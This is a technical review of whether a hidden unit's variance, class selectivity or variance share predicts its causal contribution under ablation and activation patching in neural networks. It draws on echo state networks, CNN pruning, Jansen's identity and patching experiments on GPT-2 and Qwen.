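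Suppose a unit's output is the tanh of the sum of its two inputs, and the first input is 1. If the second is 0, the output is tanh(1), or 0.76, and the first input gets all the credit. If the second is 3, the first input raises the output by 0.76 when it is added first, but by only 0.004 when it is added second, because the output is already close to its limit of 1. Its credit is the average of the two, 0.38. The first input's activity is 1 in both cases, so its activity alone does not determine its credit.

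The main experiment used an echo state network, in which the connections among the hidden nodes are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the readout, the weights that combine the nodes' activities into the output. Fakhar and colleagues used a network of 36 nodes and fitted the readout by linear regression so that the network would continue the Mackey–Glass series, a standard chaotic signal. After training, the network took its own output as input. The researchers deleted nodes in many combinations, retraining the readout after each deletion to keep the network stable, and calculated each node's credit over time.

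The researchers had expected a node's activity to differ from its contribution to the output but still be a good indicator of it. Activity did differ from contribution, but it was not a good indicator. The activity of node 32 stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet its contribution was large. Across the nodes, the correlation over time between activity and contribution ranged from positive to negative. The paper shows these correlations in a histogram and gives no average. The nodes with the most positive, the most negative and no correlation had very similar activity, but their contributions looked quite different.

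The readout weights partly explain the mismatch between activity and contribution. Node 22, with the largest weight, varied little in activity but a lot in contribution, and node 12, with the smallest, did the reverse. This pattern held in 50 repetitions with different random seeds. Activity and contribution also did not match in a second network, whose 100 nodes generated sine waves at a requested frequency.

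However, the weights cannot explain the low correlations. Because the readout is linear, a node's direct effect on the output is its activity times a constant. If deleting the node removed only this effect, every correlation would be 1 or −1. The low values must come from the other changes that follow a deletion: the remaining nodes lose an input, the altered output feeds back into the network, and the readout is retrained. Fakhar and colleagues report that the retraining does not affect the pattern, so interactions among the nodes are the likely cause.

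This experiment clearly shows that a node's activity can differ from its causal contribution, but it is weaker evidence about variance shares in trained networks. The freely running network received only a constant input, so there were no input factors to divide a node's variance between. Faintly active nodes like number 32 count against ranking nodes by the size of their variation more than against ranking them by share, because faint activity does not lower a share. Most importantly, training did not change the hidden nodes, so the experiment does not test the argument that training makes variation a sign of use.

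### The dispute over class-selective units

Most of the evidence from trained networks concerns one input factor, the class of the pictured object. Image classifiers contain units that respond much more strongly to one class than to the others, and researchers have often pointed to such units to explain what a network does. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether these units matter, using an index adapted from neuroscience:

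selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation over all other classes. For units whose activation is never negative, the index runs from 0 (the same mean for every class) to 1 (active for one class only).

Like selectivity, the first-order share of class is computed from the class means, but it divides their variance by the unit's total variance, which includes variation among pictures of the same class. The two measures can differ greatly. With ten equally common classes, if a unit is 1 for every picture in five of them and 0 for the rest, class explains all of its variance, but its selectivity is only 0.38. Adding a constant 5 to its activation lowers the selectivity to 0.05 and leaves the share at 1. If a unit is instead 100 for one in every hundred pictures of a single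 class and 0 otherwise, its selectivity is 1, but class explains less than 1% of its variance.

Results about the index therefore apply only loosely to variance shares. Morcos and colleagues also repeated their experiments with mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about the class from a unit's activation and can be high for units that respond to several classes. This measure is closer to a variance share, and the results were similar.

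They set each unit to zero in turn and compared the damage with the unit's selectivity. In a small network for handwritten digits, the Spearman correlation between the two was 0.095. In 11-layer convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was none in the later layers. In a 50-layer network for ImageNet, removing highly selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

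Scoring the damage over all classes can understate how much selective units contribute. A unit with a selectivity of 1 is already at zero for every picture outside one class, so setting it to zero can only change the network's output for pictures of that class. In ImageNet, these are one picture in a thousand, so overall accuracy can hardly fall, however much the class depends on the unit. Less selective units can affect overall accuracy more, but a low overall damage score is still hard to interpret.

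*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that ablating a single unit barely changed overall accuracy but could sharply lower accuracy for particular classes. In the fifth convolutional layer, the largest drop for a single class was 50%, and for more than half of the units, ablation lowered accuracy by over 10% in at least one class. The validation sets had only 50 images per class for ImageNet and 200 for the scene dataset Places, so some of these largest drops probably come from a few borderline images.

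Selectivity was also a poor predictor of ablation effects when they were measured separately for each class. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reports a correlation of only about 0.22 in absolute value between a unit's selectivity and the largest effect of ablating it on any class. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) points out that the class impaired by ablating a unit was not always the one the unit was selective for.

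### Ranking units within a layer

Amjad and colleagues removed neurons cumulatively to account for redundancy among them. They trained fully connected networks on three datasets of small images, with 35 to 50 random initializations for each setting. They then ranked the neurons by a measure such as mutual information with the class and set progressively more of them to zero, starting from either end of the ranking. They compared this with removing neurons in random order.

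Ranking the neurons of all layers together gave a result similar to that of Morcos and colleagues. Removing the neurons with the least information about the class did more harm than removing neurons at random. Ranking each layer's neurons separately reversed the result, at least for networks of ReLU units, whose activation is either zero or positive. Removing the least informative neurons in a layer then generally did little harm, while removing the most informative did a lot.

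The two results are compatible because both information and importance change with depth. Individual neurons in the first hidden layer carry little information about the class, but all later layers depend on them. A ranking of the whole network puts most of them at the bottom, so removing the lowest-ranked neurons mostly deletes the first layer. Amjad and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within each group reverses in the pooled data. They advise against comparing such measures across layers. The same caution should apply to variance shares, since Kharyuk and colleagues found that the share attributed to class rises with depth.

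The agreement within layers was weak for networks with sigmoid units, which squeeze activations smoothly into the range 0 to 1, and for networks trained with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training. Some of the agreement comes from inactive neurons. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, about 70 of the 250 neurons were active. Deleting those 70 left the network unable to classify, and deleting the others made almost no difference. Almost any measure would rank the inactive neurons last, so the results for this layer are little evidence of whether the measure orders the active ones correctly.

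Amjad and colleagues also ranked neurons by entropy. They reduced each activation to "on" or "off", so ranking by entropy is the same as ranking by variance. In the first hidden layer, entropy predicted the damage better than chance but less clearly than mutual information did. They explain that a neuron may follow a feature that varies a lot but is irrelevant to the classification. This supports dividing a unit's variance among factors, provided the network needs the factor in question for its task.

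### Training networks with less selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos argued that ablation could not settle the question, because it removes a unit from a network that learned to work with that unit in place. They instead added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised the average selectivity of all units, and trained 20 networks at each strength of that term.

In an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a moderate penalty on selectivity lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Lowering selectivity further, to 0.12, returned accuracy to about its original level. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network could lose more than half of its selectivity without losing accuracy, and 95% of it with a drop of about two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in every network. To check whether the penalty had merely moved selectivity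 from single units to combinations of units, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective linear combinations and found that these had also become less selective.

The experiment shows that networks can classify well without much class selectivity in single units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) goes further and suggests that examining class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring". But the penalty changes what every unit learns, so the result does not show that selective units contribute nothing in an ordinary network. Ablation remains the more direct test for ranking units in a given trained network.

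If class-selective units are unnecessary, it is puzzling that training produces them. To find out why, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked selectivity in ten ResNet-50 networks through 90 training passes over ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass in all four groups of layers. Over the next few passes, it fell in the first three groups but stayed high in the last.

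Ablation gave matching results. In the first three groups, removing the most selective channels first always did less harm than removing channels at random. Removing selective channels did more harm early in training than later, most clearly in the third group. In the last group, it did more harm than random removal throughout training. The scoring disadvantage of selective units cannot fully explain the results for the first three groups, because the last group had the same overall accuracy score and showed the opposite result.

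A strong penalty on selectivity in the first three groups lowered the final accuracy if it applied from the start, but barely lowered it if it began after the first pass. Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective channels in these layers are left over from early training, when they gave the network crude shortcuts for identifying the right class.

This is a problem for the claim that training leaves little unused variation. Unlike the multitask networks of Driscoll and colleagues, a standard ResNet-50 is trained without a penalty on activity. A channel's activity can apparently continue to vary with the class long after the network's output has stopped depending on that channel.

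### Early evidence from pruning

Barrett and colleagues ask what predicts a unit's importance, if not selectivity, and point to research on pruning, which makes networks smaller by deleting units that contribute little. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) made some of the earliest direct comparisons between how much a channel varies and the effect of ablating it. They removed each channel in turn, recorded the absolute change in the loss (the error that training minimises), and ranked the channels by this change. They then computed the Spearman correlation between this ranking and several others that take less computation.

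One of these used the standard deviation of the channel's activation. Another multiplied the activation by the slope of the loss with respect to it, a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the channel to zero. A third used only the size of the weights that compute the channel. The table gives the average correlation within layers. The bird and flower networks were trained first on ImageNet and then on the new pictures.

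| Network and pictures | Standard deviation | Activation × slope | Size of incoming weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| AlexNet, birds | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

In the four fine-tuned networks, a channel's variation predicted its importance fairly well, which is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that activity gives no information about causal contribution. In AlexNet on its original task, however, the correlation between variation and importance was only 0.19. Molchanov and colleagues do not explain the difference. Fine-tuning on a narrower task may leave many channels with little variation and little use, which would make the channels easier to rank.

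Adding the slope improved the correlation in every row, as expected if activity leaves out how later layers use a channel. The improvement was largest for AlexNet on ImageNet. But the size of the incoming weights, which contains no information about later layers, did equally well there, so the slope is not the only quantity that can make up for what the standard deviation misses.

These correlations concern the size of a channel's variation, so they do not test variance shares directly. Mutual information between a channel and the correct class is closer to a variance share, and its correlation for VGG-16 on birds was only 0.28, half that of the standard deviation.

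### Decomposing contributions instead of activations

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) therefore analyse contributions from the start in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. They describe a unit by its receptive field (its sensitivity to the input) and its projective field (its effect on the output). A unit's contribution combines the two, whereas variance shares concern only the receptive field.

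Their method, CODEC, works in four steps.

1. For each picture, estimate how much every hidden unit adds to or subtracts from the score of the network's top answer. The estimate averages the slope of that score along a path from a baseline input to the picture. The contributions in a layer then add up to the score.
2. Sum the contributions over the positions in each channel, which leaves one number per channel and picture.
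3. Train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each picture's list of contributions from a few recurring patterns, or modes.
4. For a chosen class, find the mode that correlates best with it and ablate the channels with the most weight in that mode.

For comparison, they also ran the last two steps on activations. In ResNet-50, targeting channels by contribution modes instead took fewer ablations to stop the network from recognising the chosen class, and harmed other classes less. For the class "black widow", ablating 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Contributions also have a sign, which activations in a ReLU network lack, and a strongly active channel can contribute negatively to the output.

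The contrast was sharper in ViT-B, an image transformer. In the deeper half of the network, ablating the channels from a class's activation mode hurt other classes more than the class itself. Yet the activation modes' correlation with the classes rose with depth and was higher than that of the contribution modes. The units that best indicated a class were thus poor targets for removing it, and Melander and colleagues suggest that some of them work against the class they represent. This is probably the strongest evidence for the position, because it comes from a trained network and, unlike most of the earlier selectivity experiments, uses a score for the class in question.

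The evidence still covers only groups of channels and one factor. The transformer test was also small, with six trials per layer, ten classes per trial and ten pictures per class. A different way of choosing channels from their activations might have done better, and the experiment did not include variance shares.

CODEC also weakens the argument that variance shares save computation, because it too needs no separate set of runs for each unit. It computed the contributions in all 16 blocks of ResNet-50 for 50,000 images in about four hours on one GPU.

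### Agreement in particular layers and for particular factors

Defenders of variance shares can reply that the shares and ablation effects may agree closely in some parts of a network even when their average correlation is weak. Examples include the reversal that Amjad and colleagues found within layers and the last group of layers in ResNet-50. In VGG-16 trained on birds, the correlation between a channel's standard deviation and its ablation effect ranged from 0.42 in the fourth and eighth layers to 0.78 in the first. This reply is useful only if someone can predict where the agreement will hold, since a few of many layers will show a high correlation by chance. For class, there is good reason to expect agreement near the output, where the network has to separate the classes.

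Averages over classes can also hide large effects on individual classes. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) deleted half of the first convolutional layer in a network that recognises handwritten Japanese characters, and accuracy fell by 30.9 percentage points for one character and by 0.4 for another. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), removing 10% or 25% of the filters in certain layers of a larger network improved accuracy for some classes. When some classes gain and others lose, overall accuracy can stay nearly constant even though the ablated units affect both. Meyes and colleagues therefore calculate a second selectivity index for each unit, based on how ablating it changes accuracy in each class. They conclude that neither the size or selectivity of a unit's activation nor the effect of ablating it is enough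 on its own to establish the unit's importance.

Morcos and colleagues studied selectivity for classes and caution that their results may not extend to features such as the orientation of an edge. An experiment by Ukita, described by Amjad and colleagues, provides some evidence that they do not. Ukita ablated filters according to how selectively they responded to orientation. In the early layers, removing the orientation-selective filters harmed classification more than removing unselective ones, while in deeper layers ablation had little overall effect. Class selectivity, however, was a more misleading guide to importance in early layers than in deeper ones, so even within the same part of a network, sensitivity to only some factors may indicate a unit's causal role.

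## The case that the two measures agree under stated conditions

A third view is that variance analysis and intervention agree exactly if both measure the same quantity. On this view, they appear to conflict because a fraction of a unit's own variance is compared with the size of a change in the output, and these need not match. The argument relies on an identity that Michiel Jansen published in 1999, which expresses a total share as the result of an experiment.

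### Jansen's identity

Take a quantity Y that depends on several variables, and pick one of them, X. Record Y, draw a new value of X while holding the other variables fixed, and record the new result Y′. With the others fixed, Y and Y′ are two independent draws from the same distribution. The mean squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance:

E[(Y − Y′)² | other variables] = 2 · Var(Y | other variables)

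Averaging over the other variables and dividing by 2 · Var(Y) gives

E[(Y − Y′)²] / (2 · Var(Y)) = E[Var(Y | all variables except X)] / Var(Y)

The right-hand side defines X's total share, so a variable's total share is half the mean squared change from redrawing that variable, divided by the variance.

The contrast unit h = A + AB provides a check. Redrawing blur flips it half the time, and each flip moves the activation between 0 and either 2 or −2. The squared change is 4 when blur flips and 0 when it doesn't, so it averages 2. Half of that is 1, and dividing by the unit's variance of 2 gives 0.5, which is the total share of blur calculated earlier.

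Statisticians mostly use the identity to estimate total shares from samples. *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) uses it to build a new estimator. *Estimation and model errors in Gaussian-process-based Sensitivity Analysis of functional outputs* (2025) recommends Jansen's own estimator, partly because it is never negative and equals zero when the true share is zero. Kharyuk and colleagues' image pairs that differ only in hue are the kind the identity requires.

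A total share therefore already measures the effect of an intervention, though on an input factor rather than a unit. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, prove that seven expressions for the total index are equal. These include the variance that remains when the other variables are known, the loss of accuracy after refitting a model without the variable, and the effect of replacing the variable with a fresh draw. They conclude that the usual division between variance-based and loss-based importance measures is artificial. Their theorem concerns the input variables of a predictive model. For hidden units, the result depends on what the experimenter redraws and where they measure the change.

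### Units as variables of the output

Let Y be the network's output and let the variables be the units of one layer. If the units varied independently, resample ablation of a unit would be exactly the redraw in Jansen's identity. Half the mean squared change in Y, divided by the variance of Y, would then equal the unit's total output share, so the two measures would give the same ranking of units.

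However, units that respond to the same input are dependent. In the four-unit network this dependence is as strong as possible, because any three units determine the fourth. For example, h1 determines A, h1 and h2 together determine B, and A and B determine h3.

*The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo, 2022) explains that "redrawing" a variable can mean two things when the variables are dependent. The experimenter can draw the new value from those still possible given the other variables. This preserves the identity, but in the four-unit network only the old value is still possible, so every unit gets an output share of 0. The experimenter can instead draw from the variable's overall distribution and disregard the other variables, as in resample ablation. The result is then no longer a total share, but it is still zero only for a variable that the output does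 not depend on. For h1 to h4, the results are 0, 0.31, 0.62 and 0.006.

*MDA for random forests* (2021) shows what the second kind of redraw measures. It analyses permutation importance, in which researchers shuffle one variable's values across examples and record the loss of accuracy. This amounts to resample ablation of an input. With dependent variables, the score splits into three parts:

- the variance that the variable explains beyond the others, which is the total share before normalisation
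- the same quantity calculated as if the variable were independent of the others
- a term for how far the shuffling shifts the average prediction, which has no clear interpretation.

For h3, these parts are 0, 4 and 4, which add up to the mean squared change of 8 under resample ablation. If the units were independent, the first two parts would be equal and the shift would be zero, which gives Jansen's identity.

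Removing the dependence without changing the question is hard. Reyero Lobo and colleagues assume that no variable is an exact function of the others, and suggest filtering out duplicates or keeping one representative of each group. For hidden units, that would leave the units within a group unranked. Hahn and colleagues instead transform a network's inputs into uncorrelated combinations. Applied to a hidden layer, this would rank combinations of units rather than individual units. The combinations could also still be dependent, because uncorrelated variables can be. For example, h2 and h3 are uncorrelated, yet h3 always equals h2²/2 − 1.

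### Bounding the error from dependent units

Instead of removing the dependence, Guo and colleagues limit the error it can cause. Their ideal quantity is the total output share that a block would have if every block kept its own distribution but varied independently of the rest. They prove that

|measured score − ideal share| ≤ (16 · L · ε_int + 3 · ε_dep) / v

Here L is the largest absolute value of the output, and v is a lower bound on the output's variance in the ideal case. The swap error, ε_int, is the root-mean-square difference between the outputs in the experiment and those an exact replacement would give. The dependence error, ε_dep, is an upper bound on how much the output's variance, or the mean squared effect of a swap, would change if the blocks became independent.

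The constants come from following both errors through the calculation. The swap error shifts the mean squared change by at most 8 · L · ε_int and the output's variance by at most 4 · L · ε_int. The dependence error adds ε_dep to each bound. In their ratio, the error in the variance counts twice, so the swap error gets a factor of 8 + 2 · 4 = 16 and the dependence error a factor of 1 + 2 = 3. The proof also requires that 4 · L · ε_int + ε_dep be at most half of v, so it does not cover large errors.

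In the four-unit network, the swaps are exact and ε_int is zero. The output's variance is 6.44, and it would be 6.04 if the units were independent, so ε_dep is 0.40. The ideal share of h3 is 4/6.04, or 0.66, while resample ablation gives 0.62. The actual error is therefore 0.04, well below the bound of 0.20. Guo and colleagues also found the bound to be loose in a simulated network of two blocks, where they could control both errors. The actual error stayed below the bound in all 16 cases that met the proof's conditions. When the swaps were exact, the actual error grew roughly in proportion to the dependence error.

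An ideal share is a fraction of a variance, so it cannot exceed 1, but a measured score can. Suppose the output is the sum of two units, 10A + B and −10A. In the intact network, the 10A terms cancel, leaving an output of B, with variance 1. Resample-ablating the first unit breaks the cancellation. The mean squared change is 202, and the score is 101. The ablation gives the unit only values that it takes on ordinary inputs, but the intact network never produces most of the resulting combinations with the other unit. Scores can also exceed 1 because the substituted values are themselves unusual, as with the zero ablation of h4.

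Guo and colleagues therefore exclude any block that scores above 1 from interpretation, although they note that sampling noise or an unstable variance estimate can also cause such a score. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, they excluded three of 72 block scores across three tasks, all in the first layer. A score below 1 does not prove that the intervention was sound. In the four-unit network, every resample score is below 1, even though no unit has any variance left once the others are fixed.

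### Input factors as variables of a unit

An experimenter can't make units independent but can often make input factors independent. So now let the quantity in Jansen's identity be the activation h of one unit, and let the variables be the factors A and B. Redrawing A gives

E[(h(A′, B) − h(A, B))²] = 2 · Var(h) · (total share of A)

Factor-specific patching puts h(A′, B) in place of h(A, B) and leaves everything else in the layer unchanged. If the output is a weighted sum of the layer's units, it changes by the unit's readout weight times h(A′, B) − h(A, B). Squaring and averaging gives a conversion formula:

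Mean squared change in output = 2 · (readout weight)² · Var(h) · (total share of A)

The formula is this report's own derivation. It requires A′ to be drawn from the distribution of A given the other factors, so drawing A′ without regard to B works only if the factors are independent. If they are dependent, the experimenter can draw A′ from its distribution at the current value of B, and the formula still holds. The total share may then be close to zero even for a factor the unit relies on, as in Cho and Joseph's example of two perfectly correlated factors.

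The formula does not need independent units. The other units keep their values from the original run, so they add the same amount to the output before and after patching, and their contributions cancel. The four-unit network confirms this, even though its units determine one another:

| Unit | Readout weight | Variance | Total share of A | Conversion formula | Patching, A redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
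| h1 = 3A | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| h2 = A + B | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| h3 = AB | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| h4 = 5 + 0.2A | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The causal effect depends on three things, and a normalised share includes only one of them, so h1, h3 and h4 can all have a total share of 1 while their effects are 0, 8 and 0.08.

Differences in readout weight and activation variance can easily outweigh differences in the share. A unit with a share of 0.9 has three times the effect of an otherwise identical unit with a share of 0.3. But doubling the readout weight multiplies the effect by four, and so does doubling the standard deviation of the activation. The two rankings agree if the product of squared weight and variance is about the same for all units, or if it rises with the share. Training may produce such a pattern, but the identity gives no reason to expect it. Kharyuk and colleagues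 found no connection between a unit's overall variation and its sensitivity to a single augmentation, which suggests that the variance, at least, does not rise with the share. The readout weight seems to matter in real networks too, since Molchanov and colleagues got better predictions in their pruning experiments when they included the slope of the loss.

With a linear readout, a unit's total share for a factor is the effect of redrawing that factor relative to the effect of redrawing all the factors together. Redrawing them all is resample ablation, which changes the output by a mean square of 2 · (readout weight)² · Var(h). Dividing the conversion formula by this leaves only the total share. For h2, patching A gives 2 and resample ablation gives 4, so the ratio is 0.5, which is h2's total share for A. Total shares show how far a unit's influence depends on a factor, but not which unit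 has the most influence.

A researcher can compute the causal ranking without patching every unit. The activations recorded for the shares also give the variances, and the readout weights can be read directly from the network. Estimating those weights by regressing the output on the recorded activations can give wrong values. In the four-unit network, regressing the output on h1 gives a slope of 0.4, because h1 follows A and the output contains A. With that slope, the conversion formula would give h1 an effect of 2.88, larger than h2's, although h1's real effect is zero.

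The published result closest to the formula is by Guo and colleagues and concerns second prompts that share either the subject or the relation of a fact. They assume that a block's activity is the sum of a subject part, a relation part and unrelated variation, and that the output responds almost linearly to this activity. If the second prompt keeps the subject, only the relation part and the unrelated variation change. The score is then the variance of these two, measured along the direction the output responds to, divided by the output's variance. Subtracting the score for prompts that keep the relation cancels the unrelated variation. The sign of the difference shows whether the block passes on more information about the relation or the subject.

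This result also requires independent factors, since the distribution of relations must not depend on the subject. It covers whole blocks and allows a slightly curved readout, but it includes an error term. Unlike the conversion formula, it assumes that the two factors do not interact inside the block.

The conversion formula does not extend to every kind of ablation. With a linear readout, the mean squared change in the output under zero ablation is (readout weight)² · (variance + mean²). Variance shares do not include the mean. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for ablations that alter a network's weights. In its model, the effect of patching a component depends on how much the component's signal differs between two inputs. The effect of ablation depends on another quantity, and neither limits the other without further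 assumptions.

### When the readout is nonlinear

The layers after a hidden unit are usually nonlinear, so the readout weight becomes a local slope that varies with the input. The conversion formula can then fail in two ways.

The formula can fail when the slope varies together with the change in activation. Suppose a unit equals A in blurred pictures and 0 in sharp ones, while the later layers use the unit only in sharp pictures, with a slope of 1. The unit's variance is 0.5, A's total share is 1, and the mean squared slope is 0.5, so the formula predicts an effect of 0.5. The real effect is zero, because the unit varies only in blurred pictures, where the later layers don't use it. In such cases, the effect also depends on the other units, since they can control the slope.

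The formula can also fail when the slope changes between the old activation and the new one. If h = A and the output is h², the local slope is 2 or −2, and the formula predicts a mean squared change of 8. But the output doesn't change, because h² is 1 whether A is 1 or −1.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* gives an exact account of similar errors for features in language models. It compares two predictions of what an intervention will do. One comes from a straight line fitted to the output and the feature's activation across ordinary prompts. The other multiplies the intended change by the local slope on each prompt and averages the results. The gap between them has three parts:

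- the difference between the slope of the fitted line and the average local slope, which arises when the response is curved
- the effect of other activations that vary with the feature in ordinary prompts but that the intervention leaves alone
- the covariance between the size of the change and the local slope, as in the example with blurred pictures.

With a linear readout, the parts due to curvature and covariance vanish, but the part due to correlated activations can remain. That part gives h1 a slope of 0.4.

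The paper also proves that even a complete record of activations and outputs generally does not determine the effect of an intervention. Two networks can give the same output for every activation that ordinary prompts produce and still respond differently to a change in a direction along which those activations never vary. To determine the effect, the researcher needs the slopes from inside the network.

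In experiments on four language models, local slopes were much better predictors than fitted lines. When the researchers pushed activations a small distance along a feature's direction, the slopes predicted the effect almost exactly, while the fitted lines' coefficients were typically more than a hundred times too large. The researchers had chosen these features for their large coefficients. When the push was as large as the feature's highest observed activation, the slopes still gave the right sign in nearly all cases. At five times that size, the real effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most features. Among zero ablations that had any effect, the slopes gave the right sign in 91–97% of cases and the fitted lines in 17–35%.

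These results concern features, which combine many neurons, and do not test the conversion formula. But factor-specific patching also replaces an activation with one that the network produces on another ordinary input, so the changes should seldom be extreme. Local slopes may therefore be accurate enough to rank units in many cases. Researchers would have to average the squared product of slope and change over inputs, because averaging the two separately ignores their covariance.

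### What intrinsic causal attribution adds

In *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2020) propose a single measure that is both variance-based and causal by definition. They write each variable as a function of its direct causes and its own independent noise. A variable's intrinsic contribution is how much learning its noise reduces uncertainty about the target. The matching intervention redraws the noise but keeps the rule that connects the variable to its causes, whereas ablation overrides that rule.

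A hidden unit without noise only passes on what it receives from its inputs, so its intrinsic contribution is zero, even if overwriting it would completely change the target. All four units in the example network, including h3, get zero, so the measure cannot rank them. In networks with internal noise, such as those Driscoll and colleagues trained, the measure would count the noise a unit adds, not the signal it carries.

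Saha and colleagues apply the idea only to a network's inputs. They prove that when the inputs are independent, each factor's attribution is its Shapley effect on the output. In the four-unit network, the attribution is 0.53 for A and 0.47 for B, regardless of which units pass the factors on.

The idea is more useful when the input factors are dependent. Saha and colleagues express dependent inputs in terms of independent noise terms, then redraw the noise terms and calculate the explained variance with Jansen's estimator. The same step would let the conversion formula apply to image changes with on/off switches. An experimenter could draw the switch and a provisional strength independently, and apply the strength only if the switch is on. These two draws are independent even though the switch and the final strength are not, so they can be used as the factors both for calculating the total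 shares and for patching. Saha and colleagues needed a known causal graph and a trained generative model to recover the noise terms in existing datasets, but an experimenter who generates the inputs already has the draws.

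## Whether removing a unit and replacing its activation give the same ranking

Variance-based measures can agree with one kind of ablation and disagree with another. With a linear readout, the three common replacements have these effects:

| Replacement | Mean squared change in the output |
|---|---|
| The unit's mean | weight² · variance |
| Its value on another random input | 2 · weight² · variance |
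| Zero | weight² · (variance + mean²) |

Resample ablation has twice the effect of mean ablation because it removes the unit's signal and also adds an unrelated signal of the same variance. This factor is the same for every unit, so the two methods rank units in the same order.

Zero ablation can give a different ranking because its score also depends on the unit's mean activation, which is why it ranked h4 first in the four-unit network. This mean need not affect what the network computes. For example, if a unit has weight 1 and its activation is +1 or −1 with equal probability, adding 5 to the activation and subtracting 5 from the output leaves the network's function and the other two scores unchanged, but raises the zero-ablation score from 1 to 26.

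A constant level can still matter because later layers may need it to work normally. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that appear when language models learn to reason, splits a head's output into a constant part, its average, and a part that varies with the input. It treats a large zero-ablation effect as evidence only that the model needs the head's complete output. In preliminary experiments, mean ablation often barely distinguished groups of heads, which would happen if the groups differed mainly in their constant parts.

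### Swapping and zeroing blocks in two language models

Guo and colleagues compared replacement with removal on the same components. They used GPT-2 small, which has 12 attention blocks and 12 MLP blocks, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a newer and larger model with 56 blocks. There were three tasks:

- factual recall, with prompts such as "Yahoo! Tech is owned by"
- indirect object identification, where a sentence mentions two people and the model must name the one who receives something
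- induction, where the model must continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the prompt.

Each task had 500 pairs of prompts. The second prompt in a pair, the donor, was one of the ten prompts most similar to the first. Prompts counted as similar if they produced a similar preference for the correct answer over a wrong one and a similar direct contribution from each layer. At the last position of the first prompt, the researchers either overwrote a block's output with the donor's or set it to zero. They then used their formula from the first section to compute a swap index and a zero index for every block.

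They interpret the difference between the two indices as a sign of the block's role. If swapping does more damage, they say the block transports content for the task. If zeroing does more damage, they call the block a substrate, meaning that later computation needs its output to be present but depends less on what that output contains.

On factual recall in GPT-2 small, the first MLP block had the highest swap index, 0.181. It ranked first with all three random seeds, scoring three to four times as high as the runner-up. In the Yahoo example, replacing the block's output with its output from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival moved "Yahoo" from 1st to 95th among the model's predictions. Other methods ranked this block much lower. It came 11th by direct logit attribution, which counts only a block's direct effect on the correct answer, 9th by zero ablation, and 13th by AtP*, which estimates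 patching effects from slopes.

The methods gave largely similar rankings on indirect object identification, with the swap index, direct logit attribution and AtP* all placing the tenth layer's attention block at or near the top. The first MLP block's swap index was 0.122 below its zero index on this task but 0.103 above it on factual recall. Guo and colleagues conclude that replacement and deletion are not interchangeable, and that standard importance scores underrate blocks that carry content.

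### Where the ninth place comes from

The published figures do not support this explanation of the first MLP block's ninth place under zero ablation. Its zero index on factual recall is 0.181 − 0.103 = 0.078. Every other block has a swap index of at most about 0.06 and a zero index at most 0.007 higher, so no other zero index can be much above 0.067. The first MLP block must therefore rank first by the zero index too. According to the caption to the paper's mean-ablation results, it ranks first under both zero and mean ablation.

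The ninth place must come from a different way of scoring the damage. In a later test, the researchers rank blocks for zero ablation by the average drop in the model's preference for the correct answer, and they probably did the same here. Increases and decreases cancel in this average. In the four-unit network, zeroing h3 raises the output by 2 half the time and lowers it by 2 the other half, so the average drop is 0 but the mean squared change is 4. The first MLP block seems to behave similarly, since zeroing it has large effects in both directions. For this block, then, squaring the change affects the ranking more than the choice between zero and a donor's activation.

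The researchers' follow-up experiment provides another explanation for the first MLP block's low rank under direct logit attribution. When they swapped the block's output but held the late attention and MLP blocks at their original outputs, the swap's effect fell by 82%. Most of the block's influence therefore passes through later blocks, and direct logit attribution leaves that influence out. The slopes used by AtP* do include later blocks, but they may predict the effect of a large change in the first layer poorly.

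### What the ratio of swapping to zeroing shows

Guo and colleagues report that swapping the first MLP block disturbs factual recall 2.31 times as much as zeroing it, and take this to show that wrong content is much more disruptive than absence. That compares the ratio with 1. With a linear readout and random donors, the table at the start of this section gives

Swap index / zero index = 2 · variance / (variance + mean²)

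The ratio is exactly 2 for any block whose relevant activation averages zero. A nonzero average lowers the ratio, and so do donors that resemble the original prompt. The value to compare with 2.31 is therefore 2, the highest ratio that a linear readout allows.

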